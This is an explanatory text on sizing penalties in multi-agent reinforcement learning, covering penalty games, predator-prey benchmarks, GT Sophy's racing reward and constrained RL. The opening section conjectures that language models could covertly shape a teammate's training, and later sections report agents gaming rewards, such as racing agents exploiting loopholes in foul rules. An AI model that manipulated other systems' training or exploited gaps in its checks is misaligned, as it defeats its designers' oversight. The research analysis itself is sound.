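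### Could agents steer each other's training?

In all these arrangements, an agent's behaviour affects its partner's reward and therefore what its partner learns. Some algorithms exploit this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes agents that consider how their actions will change the other players' learning, and notes that this often leads to cooperation.

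Another conjecture is that language models trained together could start doing this without anyone designing it, by helping a teammate when it behaves in a way they favour and hindering it when it doesn't. Suppose a teammate can work in two equally good styles, but its partner helps more after one of them, so the success rate is 90% after that style and 50% after the other. If the teammate uses both equally often, the average is 70%, so training reinforces the first style and discourages the second, each by 0.2. The designer would see that the first style seemed to work better, but not that the partner caused the difference.

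The arithmetic is sound, but whether models would hinder a teammate to bring about a later change in it is speculation. Under a shared reward, an agent that hinders its teammate also lowers its own reward, so ordinary training should push it towards helping every time. It would have to keep accepting that loss, against the pressure of training, for the sake of the later change. Individual rewards would reduce the loss, since a saboteur could still collect its own reward.

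## How large a penalty should be

In the parcel example, robot B learned to stand still because its clumsy early attempts lowered the team's reward. A penalty can also lead an agent to do nothing, because it lowers the value of every action that sometimes leads to the unwanted event, including actions the agent needs to practise. A penalty is imbalanced if its size, relative to the rewards available, makes the wrong behaviour optimal or prevents the agent from learning the right one.

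### The threshold for taking a risk

Suppose a robot can climb a steep ramp or take a safe route. The ramp earns W if the robot gets to the top and costs a penalty C if it falls, while the safe route always earns S. If the robot succeeds with probability p, the ramp is the better choice when

pW − (1 − p)C > S

Solving for the penalty gives C < (pW − S)/(1 − p). With W = 10 and S = 2, the limits are:

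| Chance of success p | Largest penalty at which the ramp is still worth trying |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 790 |

A designer might choose a penalty of 20 with a trained robot in mind, one that succeeds 90% of the time. For that robot, the ramp has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7, well above the safe route's 2. But for a beginner that succeeds 25% of the time, the ramp's expected value is 2.5 − 15 = −12.5, so the beginner learns to avoid the ramp and never reaches 90%. The Pommerman agents that never place bombs have the same problem.

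Lowering the penalty to 0.5 would let the beginner practise, but the trained robot might then take too many risks. If a fall does 20 units of damage, the ramp is worth climbing only when p is above 0.73, but with a penalty of 0.5 the robot climbs whenever p is above 0.24. A penalty that produces the right final behaviour can therefore be far too large for the start of training.

### The penalty game

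With several agents, the chance of success also depends on what the others do. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward. The number k is zero or negative:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 10 | 0 | k |
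| **A chooses 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A chooses 3** | k | 0 | 10 |

Early in training, B chooses more or less at random. Actions 1 and 3 then each earn A an average of (10 + k)/3, while the safe action 2 earns 2/3. The risky actions look better only if k is above −8. With k = −20, they average −3.3, and A starts to favour action 2.

A's caution then makes B more cautious. If A chooses action 2 half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, action 1 is better for B only if k is above −6. Both agents end up choosing action 2 and earn 2 each. This is an equilibrium, since either agent would get 0 by switching alone.

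Claus and Boutilier varied k between 0 and −100, with 100 trials per setting, and found that larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach either of the two best equilibria. At −100 they almost always settled on action 2. The agents observed each other's choices and learned a separate value for every combination of actions, including the 10 earned when both chose action 1. These separate values didn't help much, because the agents weighted each one by how often their partner had chosen the action it required.

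This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better against arbitrary choices by their partners. It can happen without a penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the agents earn 10 if both choose *a* and 0 if only one does. The other combinations earn 5 to 7. Against a random partner, *a* averages 3.3, *b* averages 3.7 and *c* averages 4.3, so the agents tend to settle on *c* and earn 7. A penalty for mismatches makes the problem worse by lowering the average for *a* further.

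The problem also gets worse as the team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the penalty game to n agents. They earn n if all choose action 1 or all choose action 3, and n/2 if all choose the safe action. They lose n if some choose action 1 and the rest choose action 3. Any other combination earns 0. If an agent's teammates act at random, action 1 averages 0 and the safe action 0.33 in a team of two. In a team of six, action 1 averages −0.74 and the safe action 0.01, because five random teammates are far more likely to produce a penalised mix of actions 1 and 3 than to all choose action 1.

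### Penalties in predator-prey experiments

Researchers usually test for relative overgeneralisation with hunters and prey on a grid. At least two hunters next to the same prey must choose "catch" at the same step, and an attempt by fewer is penalised. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) used eight hunters and eight prey, with a team reward of 10 for each capture by two hunters. VDN, which adds up one learned value per agent, did well without a penalty, became unreliable as the penalty for lone attempts grew, and failed completely at 1.5 and above. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all finished with a return of 0.

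It may seem odd that a penalty of 1.5 can outweigh a reward of 10. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, explain it with a simplified game in which two hunters stand next to a prey. Let q be the probability that the partner attempts the catch, R the reward for a capture and C the penalty, which the whole team shares. Ignoring later rewards, attempting the catch is worth qR − (1 − q)C. Holding back is worth −qC, because the partner may attempt it alone. Attempting is therefore better when

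C < qR/(1 − 2q)

If the partner attempts the catch at least half the time, no penalty is large enough to make holding back better. For a capture that takes three hunters, the same reasoning gives C < q²R/(1 − 2q). As a share of the capture reward, the limits are:

| How often each partner attempts the catch | Largest penalty, two hunters needed | Largest penalty, three hunters needed |
|---|---|---|
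| 1 time in 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 time in 6 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1 time in 10 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 1 time in 20 | 5.6% | 0.28% |

In the game that Böhmer and colleagues used, each hunter has six actions, so a random hunter next to a prey attempts the catch about one time in six. At that rate, the formula gives a maximum penalty of 2.5. VDN failed with a penalty of 1.5, perhaps because early failures quickly make hunters attempt fewer catches. If they attempt the catch only one time in ten, the maximum falls to 1.25.

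Gupta and colleagues ran their own experiments on a harder version, in which a capture required three of the eight hunters and earned a reward of 1. VDN learned the task with a penalty of 0.004 but failed at 0.008, less than 1% of the capture reward.

Two later studies used captures worth 10. Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, kept the penalty at 2 but also tried a version that required three hunters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties of 2 and 4. Their results, leaving out each study's own new method, were:

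| Study | Hunters needed | Penalty as share of capture reward | Failed | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmer and colleagues | 2 | 20% | VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning | QTRAN, slowly |
| Shi and colleagues | 2 | 20% | QMIX, QPLEX | WQMIX |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 | 20% | QMIX, QPLEX, WQMIX | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 20% | QMIX | VDN, WQMIX, QTRAN |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 40% | QMIX, VDN | WQMIX, QTRAN |
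| Gupta and colleagues | 3 | 0.4% | QMIX, QPLEX, QTRAN | VDN, WQMIX |
| Gupta and colleagues | 3 | 0.8% or more | VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, QTRAN, WQMIX | None reliably |

WQMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX are related to VDN and QMIX but are more flexible, and were designed for cases where the best action depends on what a teammate does. In some studies they work with larger penalties, but a method that can represent the right values may still not learn them in a reasonable time. With the same capture reward and a 20% penalty, VDN failed in one study and succeeded in another, so a penalty that is harmless in one training set-up may not be harmless in another.

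Newer methods can learn under larger penalties. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties of 0, 2 and 5 with eight hunters. Every method did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, hunters trained with existing methods stopped attempting captures, while those trained with a new method, MRVF, still learned the task at a penalty of 5.

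Policy-gradient methods can have the same problem. Shi and colleagues trained teams of agents, each controlling part of a simulated robot's body, and multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. The larger penalty badly hurt one policy-gradient method, HATRPO, but hurt a related method, HAPPO, much less.

### When the penalty is too large

Agents can avoid penalties in quite different ways. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes predator-prey games in which the hunters may all crowd into a corner of the grid instead of hunting.

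In competitive games, penalties may lead agents to run out the clock. In *MiniHedgemony*, a student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course, Wang and Soatto trained agents by self-play on a simplified version of a RAND Corporation wargame in which two players allocate military resources over 20 turns. With the game's own scoring, later agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. They then tried one reward that punished bad outcomes more heavily and another that penalized taking actions. Both led to passive play, and many games reached the time limit.

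Loss aversion can make both players prefer a timeout to fighting for a result. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss costs 2 and a timeout earns 0. If a player who fights wins with probability p, fighting is worthwhile only if p − 2(1 − p) > 0, so p must be greater than two-thirds. At most one player can have such a high chance of winning, and when the players are evenly matched, neither does, so both prefer to let the clock run out.

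Another explanation, from Wang and Soatto, is that the game already rewards caution and the extra terms counted it twice. Their evidence is limited because they give no timeout rates in the text and none of the agents with altered rewards passed the project's test of stable improvement. The project therefore shows that training broke down, but not how loss-averse agents would play if trained successfully.

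Ritz and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulated factory, where robots had to stop whenever an emergency signal was on. With all the penalties in place from the start, six robots learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their work within the 50-step limit. The robots got these penalties back at the end of each episode, so the penalties didn't change which policy was best and must have interfered with learning instead.

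A penalty for each step discourages delay, but it can also make an agent end the episode on purpose. Suppose a delivery robot loses 0.1 points per step for up to 200 steps, and falling down the stairs ends the episode with a penalty of 5. A robot that hasn't yet learned to find its destination loses 20 points by wandering until time runs out, but only about 5 by going straight to the stairs and falling. Raising the penalty for a fall above 20 would remove this incentive, but might also teach the robot to avoid stairs it needs to use. Reducing the step penalty to 0.02 is safer, because the robot then loses at most 4 points by wandering, which is less than the penalty for a fall.

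### When the penalty is too small

If an agent gains g by breaking a rule, a penalty of C deters it only if C is larger than g. If the program that checks for violations catches only a fraction f of them, fC has to be larger than g. With a gain of 2 and a 25% chance of detection, breaking the rule is still worthwhile on average if the penalty is below 8.

In the factory, a robot that ignored the emergency signal could finish sooner, and each step it saved was worth 0.1. Ritz and colleagues set the penalty for ignoring the signal at 1.0, ten times as much. Other violations gained the robots nothing. For example, a robot that tried to move into an occupied space stayed where it was and wasted a step. Yet without penalties, these violations continued throughout training, probably because a wasted step reduced the reward so little.

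Agents can also learn to accept a small penalty rather than avoid the failures that trigger it. Gupta and colleagues trained hunters with a penalty of 0.004 per failed attempt, so it took 250 failures to cancel the reward from one capture. They then tested the hunters at penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 without further training. Agents trained with VDN, WQMIX and another existing method, MAVEN, did badly because they had never learned to avoid failed attempts.

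The standard StarCraft reward does not penalise agents for losing their own units. Gupta and colleagues note that its designers left this penalty out to suit QMIX. When Gupta's team weighted the agents' own losses as heavily as the enemy's, QMIX and several other methods failed on many maps they could otherwise win. QMIX still worked at half that weight. Shi and colleagues managed to train agents with the full penalty and compared them with QMIX agents trained without one. On the three maps where they counted casualties, the penalised agents lost fewer units while still winning nearly every battle, so some of the other agents' losses had been unnecessary.

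A small penalty can be enough if it only has to make one way of succeeding less rewarding than another. In the hobby project *Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, a hider rewarded only for surviving camped in a corner. In an improved version, the hider lost up to 0.02 per step near a wall and gained 0.005 per step for moving quickly. Over a 200-step game, camping therefore scores up to 5 points less than running, though a hider that survives still earns a bonus of 6 either way. The developer found that these terms prevented camping better than increasing the other rewards, but gives no measurements of how often the hiders camped.

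### Introducing penalties later

Untrained agents tolerate only small penalties, so a designer can train them without the penalty and add it once they are competent. In the hunting game, this works if the agents have learned to attempt catches together more than half the time, because then no penalty is large enough to make holding back the better choice.

Shi and colleagues trained QMIX agents with no penalty until they stopped improving, then switched to the full penalty. This solved both versions of the hunting game, including the three-hunter version, which no other method they tried could solve. It also brought win rates close to 100% on four StarCraft maps with a full penalty for losses, where ordinary QMIX learned nothing useful.

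Agents still make mistakes when the penalty is introduced, and a sudden run of bad experiences can undo what they have learned. Shi and colleagues therefore carried over both the network and the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that Q-learning trains on, so new experience replaced the old successes only gradually. Agents that kept the network but started with an empty buffer did worse. PPO and similar methods don't keep such a buffer, so they can carry over only the policy and value estimates.

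A single jump from zero to the full penalty was enough in the hunting and StarCraft tests, although researchers often describe this approach as gradual. One simulated robot needed an intermediate stage when trained with HATRPO, with the penalty multiplied by 1, then 30, then 100.

The factory results were more mixed. Ritz and colleagues trained eight robots for 5,000 episodes and added some of the penalties after 2,000 and 3,000. By the end, robots that learned independently had nearly as few violations as those penalised from the start, and finished almost as quickly as those without these penalties. With VDN, violations also fell, but the robots finished only slightly faster than with full penalties throughout. The QMIX results fell in between. The researchers also increased random exploration each time they changed the reward, so the later penalties may not be the only cause of the improvements.

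Delaying the penalty lets agents break the rules freely until it begins, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for robots working around people. The delay also requires a separate penalty term that the designer can reduce, and Shi and colleagues name this requirement as their method's main limitation.

### Optimistic and lenient learning

Another approach keeps the penalty at full size but changes how agents learn from it. An optimistic learner judges each action by the best result it has produced, assuming that its partners will eventually learn to choose the actions that lead to that result. In Wei and Luke's example with actions a, b and c, the best results are 10, 6 and 7, so the agents correctly choose a.

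Optimism fails when rewards are random. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The second averages −8, but an optimistic learner prefers it because it has once earned 10. Lenient learning is a compromise in which the agent ignores most low rewards early in training, since they probably result from its partners' mistakes. As training goes on, it ignores fewer and moves towards judging actions by their average reward. Wei and Luke compared their lenient algorithm with five others on a range of small games, and it ranked in the top group more often than any of them.

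Optimism also doesn't help agents choose among several good outcomes. In the penalty game with k = −10, actions 1 and 3 can each earn at most 10. If each agent picks between them at random, they match half the time and average 0, less than the 2 they would get by playing safe. Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic agents did badly in this game. In experiments the researchers call preliminary, agents that also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action reached one of the best equilibria every time.

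More recent methods use this optimism in only one part of the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues use it only to choose exploratory actions, so the agents try promising combinations more often but still learn their values from all the rewards they receive. In a game that gives 8 for the best match and −12 for a near miss, QMIX estimated the value of the best match as −7.76 without optimistic exploration and 7.8 with it. Optimistic exploration also allowed both VDN and QMIX to learn the hunting game at penalties of 2 and 4.

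MRVF, the method that still worked at a penalty of 5, chooses a joint action in several rounds. In one example from Tao and colleagues, the best combination earns 8, mismatches earn −12, and the agents first settle on a combination worth 5. MRVF then subtracts 5 from every value and replaces negative results with zero. The 8 becomes 3 and everything else becomes 0, including the −12s, so the best combination is easy to find. This works only if the agents have already tried that combination often enough to know its value. In a random game with five agents and eight actions each, such combinations were so rare that MRVF no longer found the best one reliably, though it still did better than its rivals.

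These methods suit penalties for failed teamwork, which become rarer as partners improve. They are riskier when the penalty represents real harm that will keep happening by chance. A robot that ignores most of its early collisions may learn to treat a dangerous route as safe and have to unlearn this later.

### Scaling by severity

A designer can also penalize minor failures less than serious ones. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a light bump and 20 for a crash. If 90% of an agent's failures early in training are light bumps, its average penalty per failure is 2.9, compared with 20 if every contact counts as a crash. The agent can keep practising, and the larger penalty still strongly discourages crashes. But if half its failures are crashes, the average rises to 10.5, and the agent may still stop attempting the task. Scaling penalties by severity therefore helps most when early mistakes are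 mostly minor.

None of these studies compared a scaled penalty with a flat one, but the factory experiments show that severity alone doesn't determine how large a penalty has to be. When Ritz and colleagues tested penalties one at a time with four robots, small ones nearly eliminated illegal moves and the use of wrong machines. Collisions required a larger penalty, perhaps because avoiding them also depends on what the other robots do. Penalising the use of wrong machines also slowed the robots down, more so as the penalty grew, but penalising illegal moves didn't.

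A designer can estimate a sensible range for the penalty before training by measuring how often untrained agents succeed at the risky action and substituting that rate into the threshold formula. If the largest penalty these agents can tolerate is smaller than the harm the penalty represents, no fixed value will suit both untrained and trained agents. The penalty must then change during training, either on a schedule or through a multiplier that adjusts it to keep violations below a set limit.

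## Penalising fouls in competitive racing

A penalty is hardest to set when the offence has no exact definition. Racing cars often touch without either driver being at fault. When contact does matter, referees called stewards decide who was to blame, partly by how it affected each car's race. A program can easily detect contact, but it is hard to predict from that whether a steward would penalise one of the drivers.

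GT Sophy, which Sony's AI researchers built to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, is the best-documented attempt to train an agent under such a rule. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that it lost to four top human players in July 2021 and beat them in October. During development, some agents rammed other cars and others gave way too easily.

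### GT Sophy's reward, term by term

The agent controlled its steering, throttle and brakes ten times a second. Its reward was a weighted sum of the terms below, and the developers tuned the weights by hand:

| Term | What it measured | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, counted only while on the course | Slow driving |
| Off course | Time off the course × speed squared | Cutting corners |
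| Wall | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Hitting walls |
| Tyre slip | How much the tyres slid sideways | Losing control |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost against nearby cars | Following a rival without trying to pass |
| Any contact | 1 for each step touching another car | Collisions and pushing cars off the road |
| Rear-end contact | Squared speed difference on hitting a car ahead | Bumping rivals from behind |
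| Unsporting contact | 1 for each step of contact that was probably the agent's fault | Clear fouls at very high speed |

The off-course penalty depended on speed because a fast car gains more by cutting a corner. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, squaring the speed made the penalty too large, so the developers used the speed itself and doubled the penalty at two difficult chicanes. At Lago Maggiore, agents trained without the off-course penalty stayed within the limits on 90% of laps, compared with 98% for agents trained with it. They were also slower, at 115.07 seconds a lap compared with 114.47.

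Without the passing term, an agent behind a fast rival learned to stay there. If both cars are travelling at 70 metres per second, following for ten seconds earns 700 metres of progress, and moving from 20 metres behind to 20 metres ahead would add only 40, at the risk of a crash. The passing term rewarded the agent for every metre gained on a rival up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and subtracted the same amount for every metre lost. An agent therefore couldn't profit by repeatedly letting a rival through and passing it again.

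This resembles potential-based shaping, but without the discount factor. Let Φ be the agent's lead over a rival in metres, limited to between −40 and 20. The passing term is then roughly

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based and doesn't change which policies are best. With GT Sophy's γ of 0.9896, the remaining term is about 0.01 per step for each metre of lead. This term can make passing better than following because it slightly rewards the agent for being ahead and slightly penalises it for being behind.

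### Penalising contact or penalising fouls

In an earlier project on the same game, *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a single penalty for touching another car, whoever caused the contact. The penalty grew with the square of the agent's speed. For one agent, they doubled it in the last stage of training, after the agent had learned to race and overtake. In its fastest run, that agent passed five cars sooner than an experienced human did, but with more collisions.

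GT Sophy's developers also began by penalising all contact. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near rivals or making way for them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

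When all contact carries a penalty, the agent also pays for other drivers' mistakes, and it can avoid those only by keeping its distance. Penalising only the contact it causes removes this problem but requires a definition of fault. Suppose a fair attempt to pass is worth 10. The rival causes contact in 15% of attempts and the agent causes it in 5%. The agent could also shove the rival aside, which is worth 10 too, in a way that the designer's definition of a foul happens to miss:

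| Penalty | Value of a fair attempt | Value of the shove |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for any contact | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
| 60 for fouls only | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 |
| 15 for any contact, plus 45 for fouls | 10 − 3 − 2.25 = 4.75 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

A large penalty for any contact stops the agent from trying to pass. If only fouls carry a penalty, passing is worthwhile, but the shove is worth even more. Combining a contact penalty with an extra penalty for fouls makes only the fair attempt worthwhile. A penalty of 15 for any contact would also be enough here, but it would not deter a violent ram worth 30. The extra 45 for a foul does, provided the definition of a foul covers that kind of ram.

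To define fouls, the developers considered training a classifier to decide who had caused a collision, but they had too few labelled examples. They then wrote rules based on those examples and on conversations with stewards. According to Sony AI, the agents found loopholes in every version of the rules and could hit rivals without a penalty. Stewards and test drivers judged these agents much too aggressive.

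Just over a week before the July 2021 event, the team tested its latest agents against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents crashed into rivals to push them out of the way and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. The team was told that stewards would disqualify such agents from the real event.

The team's main change in the remaining week was to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for the worst kinds. The rear-end penalty was proportional to the square of the speed difference, so an agent that hit a car while driving 40 km/h faster was penalised 16 times as much as one driving 10 km/h faster. The unsporting-contact penalty applied only on Sarthe, where raising the penalty for any contact had made agents very timid. It covered rear-end and sideways collisions on straights, and collisions in corners unless a rival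 had hit the agent from behind.

In the first tests, the penalty for any contact made the agents avoid their rivals, but it no longer did so in later ones. Sony AI attributes this change to better driving near other cars and better training opponents. This fits the threshold for a penalty's size, because when an agent rarely causes collisions, the penalty for each one can be larger before avoiding rivals earns more reward than racing closely.

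### The defeat in July and the win in October

Four copies of GT Sophy raced the four human players on three tracks. First place earned 10 points and last place earned 1, and points were doubled on Sarthe, the final race. The agents won the first two races and held a narrow lead. The humans then took first and second on Sarthe and won overall, 86–70. The agents committed two collision infractions and received one warning, while the humans committed one infraction.

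The GT Sophy team had just made its agents less aggressive, and it lost because they were now too timid, Michael Spranger of Sony AI says in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*. On Sarthe, GT Sophy had qualified with a lap nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans', but in the race it slowed down behind cars that were too far ahead to be a danger. On the last lap, one agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him back through.

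Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the hesitation mainly to the agents' training experience. They had rarely driven with rivals 30 to 75 metres ahead. They also relied too heavily on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres, although other inputs gave its exact distance and speed. Their training opponents were too slow to pass them back, so they had little practice at defending a position, and lowering the collision penalties would not have given them more.

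The developers had 111 days before the rematch. They removed the misleading input, trained the agents to catch distant cars and gave them stronger, well-behaved opponents. An agent had spun off the track when it switched between separate policies for driving alone and in traffic in a corner, so they replaced the two with a single policy. They also made small changes to the reward and added tests for unnecessary braking.

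GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52, with its agents finishing first and second in every race. On the Sarthe track, however, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The agent that started at the front collided with a human in the first chicane and dropped to last place, but came back to win.

The start of that race had been especially hard to train for. Eight GT Sophy cars might get through the first chicane smoothly, but there was always some bumping when humans were among them. The developers tried many versions of the reward before they found a policy that their test drivers accepted and that didn't lose too many places. The agents used this policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

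### How much the penalties contributed

To measure the effect of the collision penalties, Wurman's team trained new agents without some or all of them. Each version raced in teams of four against copies of the October agent, over ten seven-lap races on Sarthe. The researchers recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough guide to how often a steward might intervene. Agents trained without the any-contact penalty but with the more selective penalties were notably more aggressive, and those trained with no collision penalties were more aggressive still. Test drivers and stewards found both versions much too unsportsmanlike.

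The choice of training opponents also changed how the agents behaved. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had never learned to deal with other driving styles. Those trained against aggressive agents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away and became less competitive. The usual mix of opponents produced better scores and fewer questionable collisions.

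People also decided which of the agents trained with this reward were fair enough to race. Driving skills and behaviour kept varying slightly even after training had levelled off, so the team saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the course. A committee reviewed the best ones, including videos of their driving, and test drivers then raced against the finalists.

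In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee argued that the discussion of etiquette seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. This is a fair description of the reward, since none of its terms penalised unfair blocking and the passing term even encouraged agents to defend their position. But testers had complained about blocking as well as ramming, and a driver can block unfairly without touching anyone. Another referee objected to the amount of human guidance, and the researchers replied that it was necessary because the rules of sportsmanship are imprecise.

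GT Sophy has been a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the project's hardest problem.

### Later racing agents

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for Gran Turismo 7 that drives using a camera view and sensors on its own car. GT Sophy received the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, but this agent has to infer them. Only its critic receives the full information, and only during training.

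The agent's reward follows GT Sophy's, with a weight of 1 for each metre of progress, 3 for each metre gained on a rival and −6 for each step in contact. A second collision penalty is half the squared speed difference between the cars. Suppose the agent nudges a rival for half a second (five steps) while going 2 metres per second faster. If the formula uses metres per second, the penalties total 5 × (6 + 2) = 40. Passing the rival, from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead, adds 180, so the nudge increases the total reward if it makes the pass possible. A single step of contact at a difference of 20 metres per second brings a penalty of 206, which is more than the reward for the pass.

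Lee and colleagues also screened the trained agents for contact. From each of three training runs, they chose the saved version that won by the largest distance among those that spent less time touching other cars than a human champion did in his worst race. This limit is lenient because an agent could meet it and still usually make more contact than the champion.

In four-lap races from last place on a grid of 20 cars, the agent outperformed the champion on the Tokyo and Spa tracks and beat most of his results on Sarthe. Despite the screening, it spent more time in contact than he did on Sarthe. The researchers suggest that chance played a part, because most collisions happened at the first corner, where small differences can change the whole race. The selection method may also have contributed, because when contact time varies this much by chance, some versions pass the screening by luck.

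*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the collision penalty and ends the episode after a collision instead, to keep the agent from avoiding other cars too much. The agent then loses only the reward it would have earned later. With γ = 0.99, a skilled driver earning 1 per step loses about 100, while a beginner earning 0.1 loses about 10, so the loss from a crash grows with the agent's skill. This works only if driving on earns positive reward. Otherwise, the agent may crash on purpose to end the episode, like the delivery robot that threw itself down the stairs. The method also doesn't distinguish between causing a crash and being hit.

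### What contact time leaves out

Contact time doesn't show who was at fault, because both cars record the same amount even if one rammed the other. It also doesn't reflect the consequences. If one agent taps a rival for a tenth of a second and sends it off the track, while two others rub doors harmlessly for a full second, the harmless incident counts as ten times worse. A steward watching the replay would see who moved into whom, whether the other driver had room and what happened next.

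*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which tests reward functions written by language models, treats contact time as only a proxy for sportsmanship. It also counts time off the course, because some agents gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. It places agents last if they exceed the limit on either measure.

Contact time also misses unfair blocking. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) adds two blocking rules to a simulated race between an attacker and a defender just ahead of it. The defender is blocking if it is in front and the cars' centres are no more than a car's width apart sideways. The "one-motion" rule forbids the defender from blocking again after it has stopped. The "enough-space" rule forbids it from moving in front of a clearly faster attacker that is already passing close to the edge of the track.

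The cars plan their moves with a tree search rather than learning them by reinforcement. Each tries to gain distance on the other, and the defender loses 15 points for breaking a rule. The researchers simulated 50 starting positions on a straight, varying which of the cars took the one-motion rule into account:

| Who takes the rule into account | Attacker's average lead at the end | Defender's violation rate |
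|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% |
| Both | 4.27 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% |

The attacker got past only when both cars took the rule into account. An attacker that didn't account for it predicted that the defender would block again, so it never tried to pass. The first two rows show that the rule set the defender back about 6.4 metres, worth roughly 6 to 7 points, so a penalty of 15 was enough to make it obey. The planner ruled out collisions, so contact time would have been zero even where the defender broke the rule 94% of the time.

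These exact rules can also assign fault incorrectly, because they define blocking only by the cars' relative positions. If an attacker weaves from side to side behind a defender driving straight ahead, the defender counts as repeatedly starting and stopping a block, which breaks the one-motion rule.

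## Constraints in place of fixed penalties

GT Sophy's developers tuned its collision penalties by hand. Designers often know what result they would accept, such as no more contact than a careful human driver makes, but not which penalty will produce it. With a fixed penalty, the number of unwanted events depends on how much the agent gains from them. Designers can instead set a constraint that limits the average number of events, and the training program finds the penalty needed to meet that limit.

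To write this down, the designer gives the agent a cost separate from its reward, such as 1 for each collision. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the constrained problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Many methods solve it through the Lagrangian, which combines the two parts:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. While λ stays the same, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, just as it would under a fixed penalty. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and changes the price:

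λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The penalty weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it. The step size η determines how fast the weight changes.

### A price that adjusts itself

Suppose a delivery robot driving at speed v earns 12v − v² per shift, because it drops parcels if it goes too fast, and has v collisions on average. With no penalty it does best at speed 6. With a price of λ per collision, its best speed is 6 − λ/2. The designer allows 2 collisions per shift and sets η to 1:

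| Round | Price λ | Collisions | Over the limit by | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The adjustable penalty approaches 8, at which point the robot drives at speed 2 and has 2 collisions. A fixed penalty of 8 would have produced the same behaviour, but the designer would have had to know that number in advance.

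The right penalty also changes as the other robots learn. If they learn to keep out of the way and collisions fall by two thirds at every speed, the robot can drive at full speed and still have only 2 collisions, so the right penalty is 0. If they get in the way more often and collisions double, the right penalty is 5, which slows the robot to speed 1. A fixed penalty of 8 is too high in both cases. It slows the robot unnecessarily in the first and makes it stop in the second.

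Sometimes no fixed penalty is enough by itself to produce the best policy. Suppose the robot has only two routes, a short one that earns 10 with 4 collisions and a long one that earns 2 with none, and the limit is 1 collision on average. The best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and earns 4 on average. But the robot always prefers the short route if the penalty per collision is below 2, and the long route if it is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of the routes is equally good, so the penalty doesn't steer the robot towards the best one. A penalty of 2 still gives the right value, since both routes are then worth 4 in the Lagrangian. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a penalty giving the right value exists for a single agent under general conditions.

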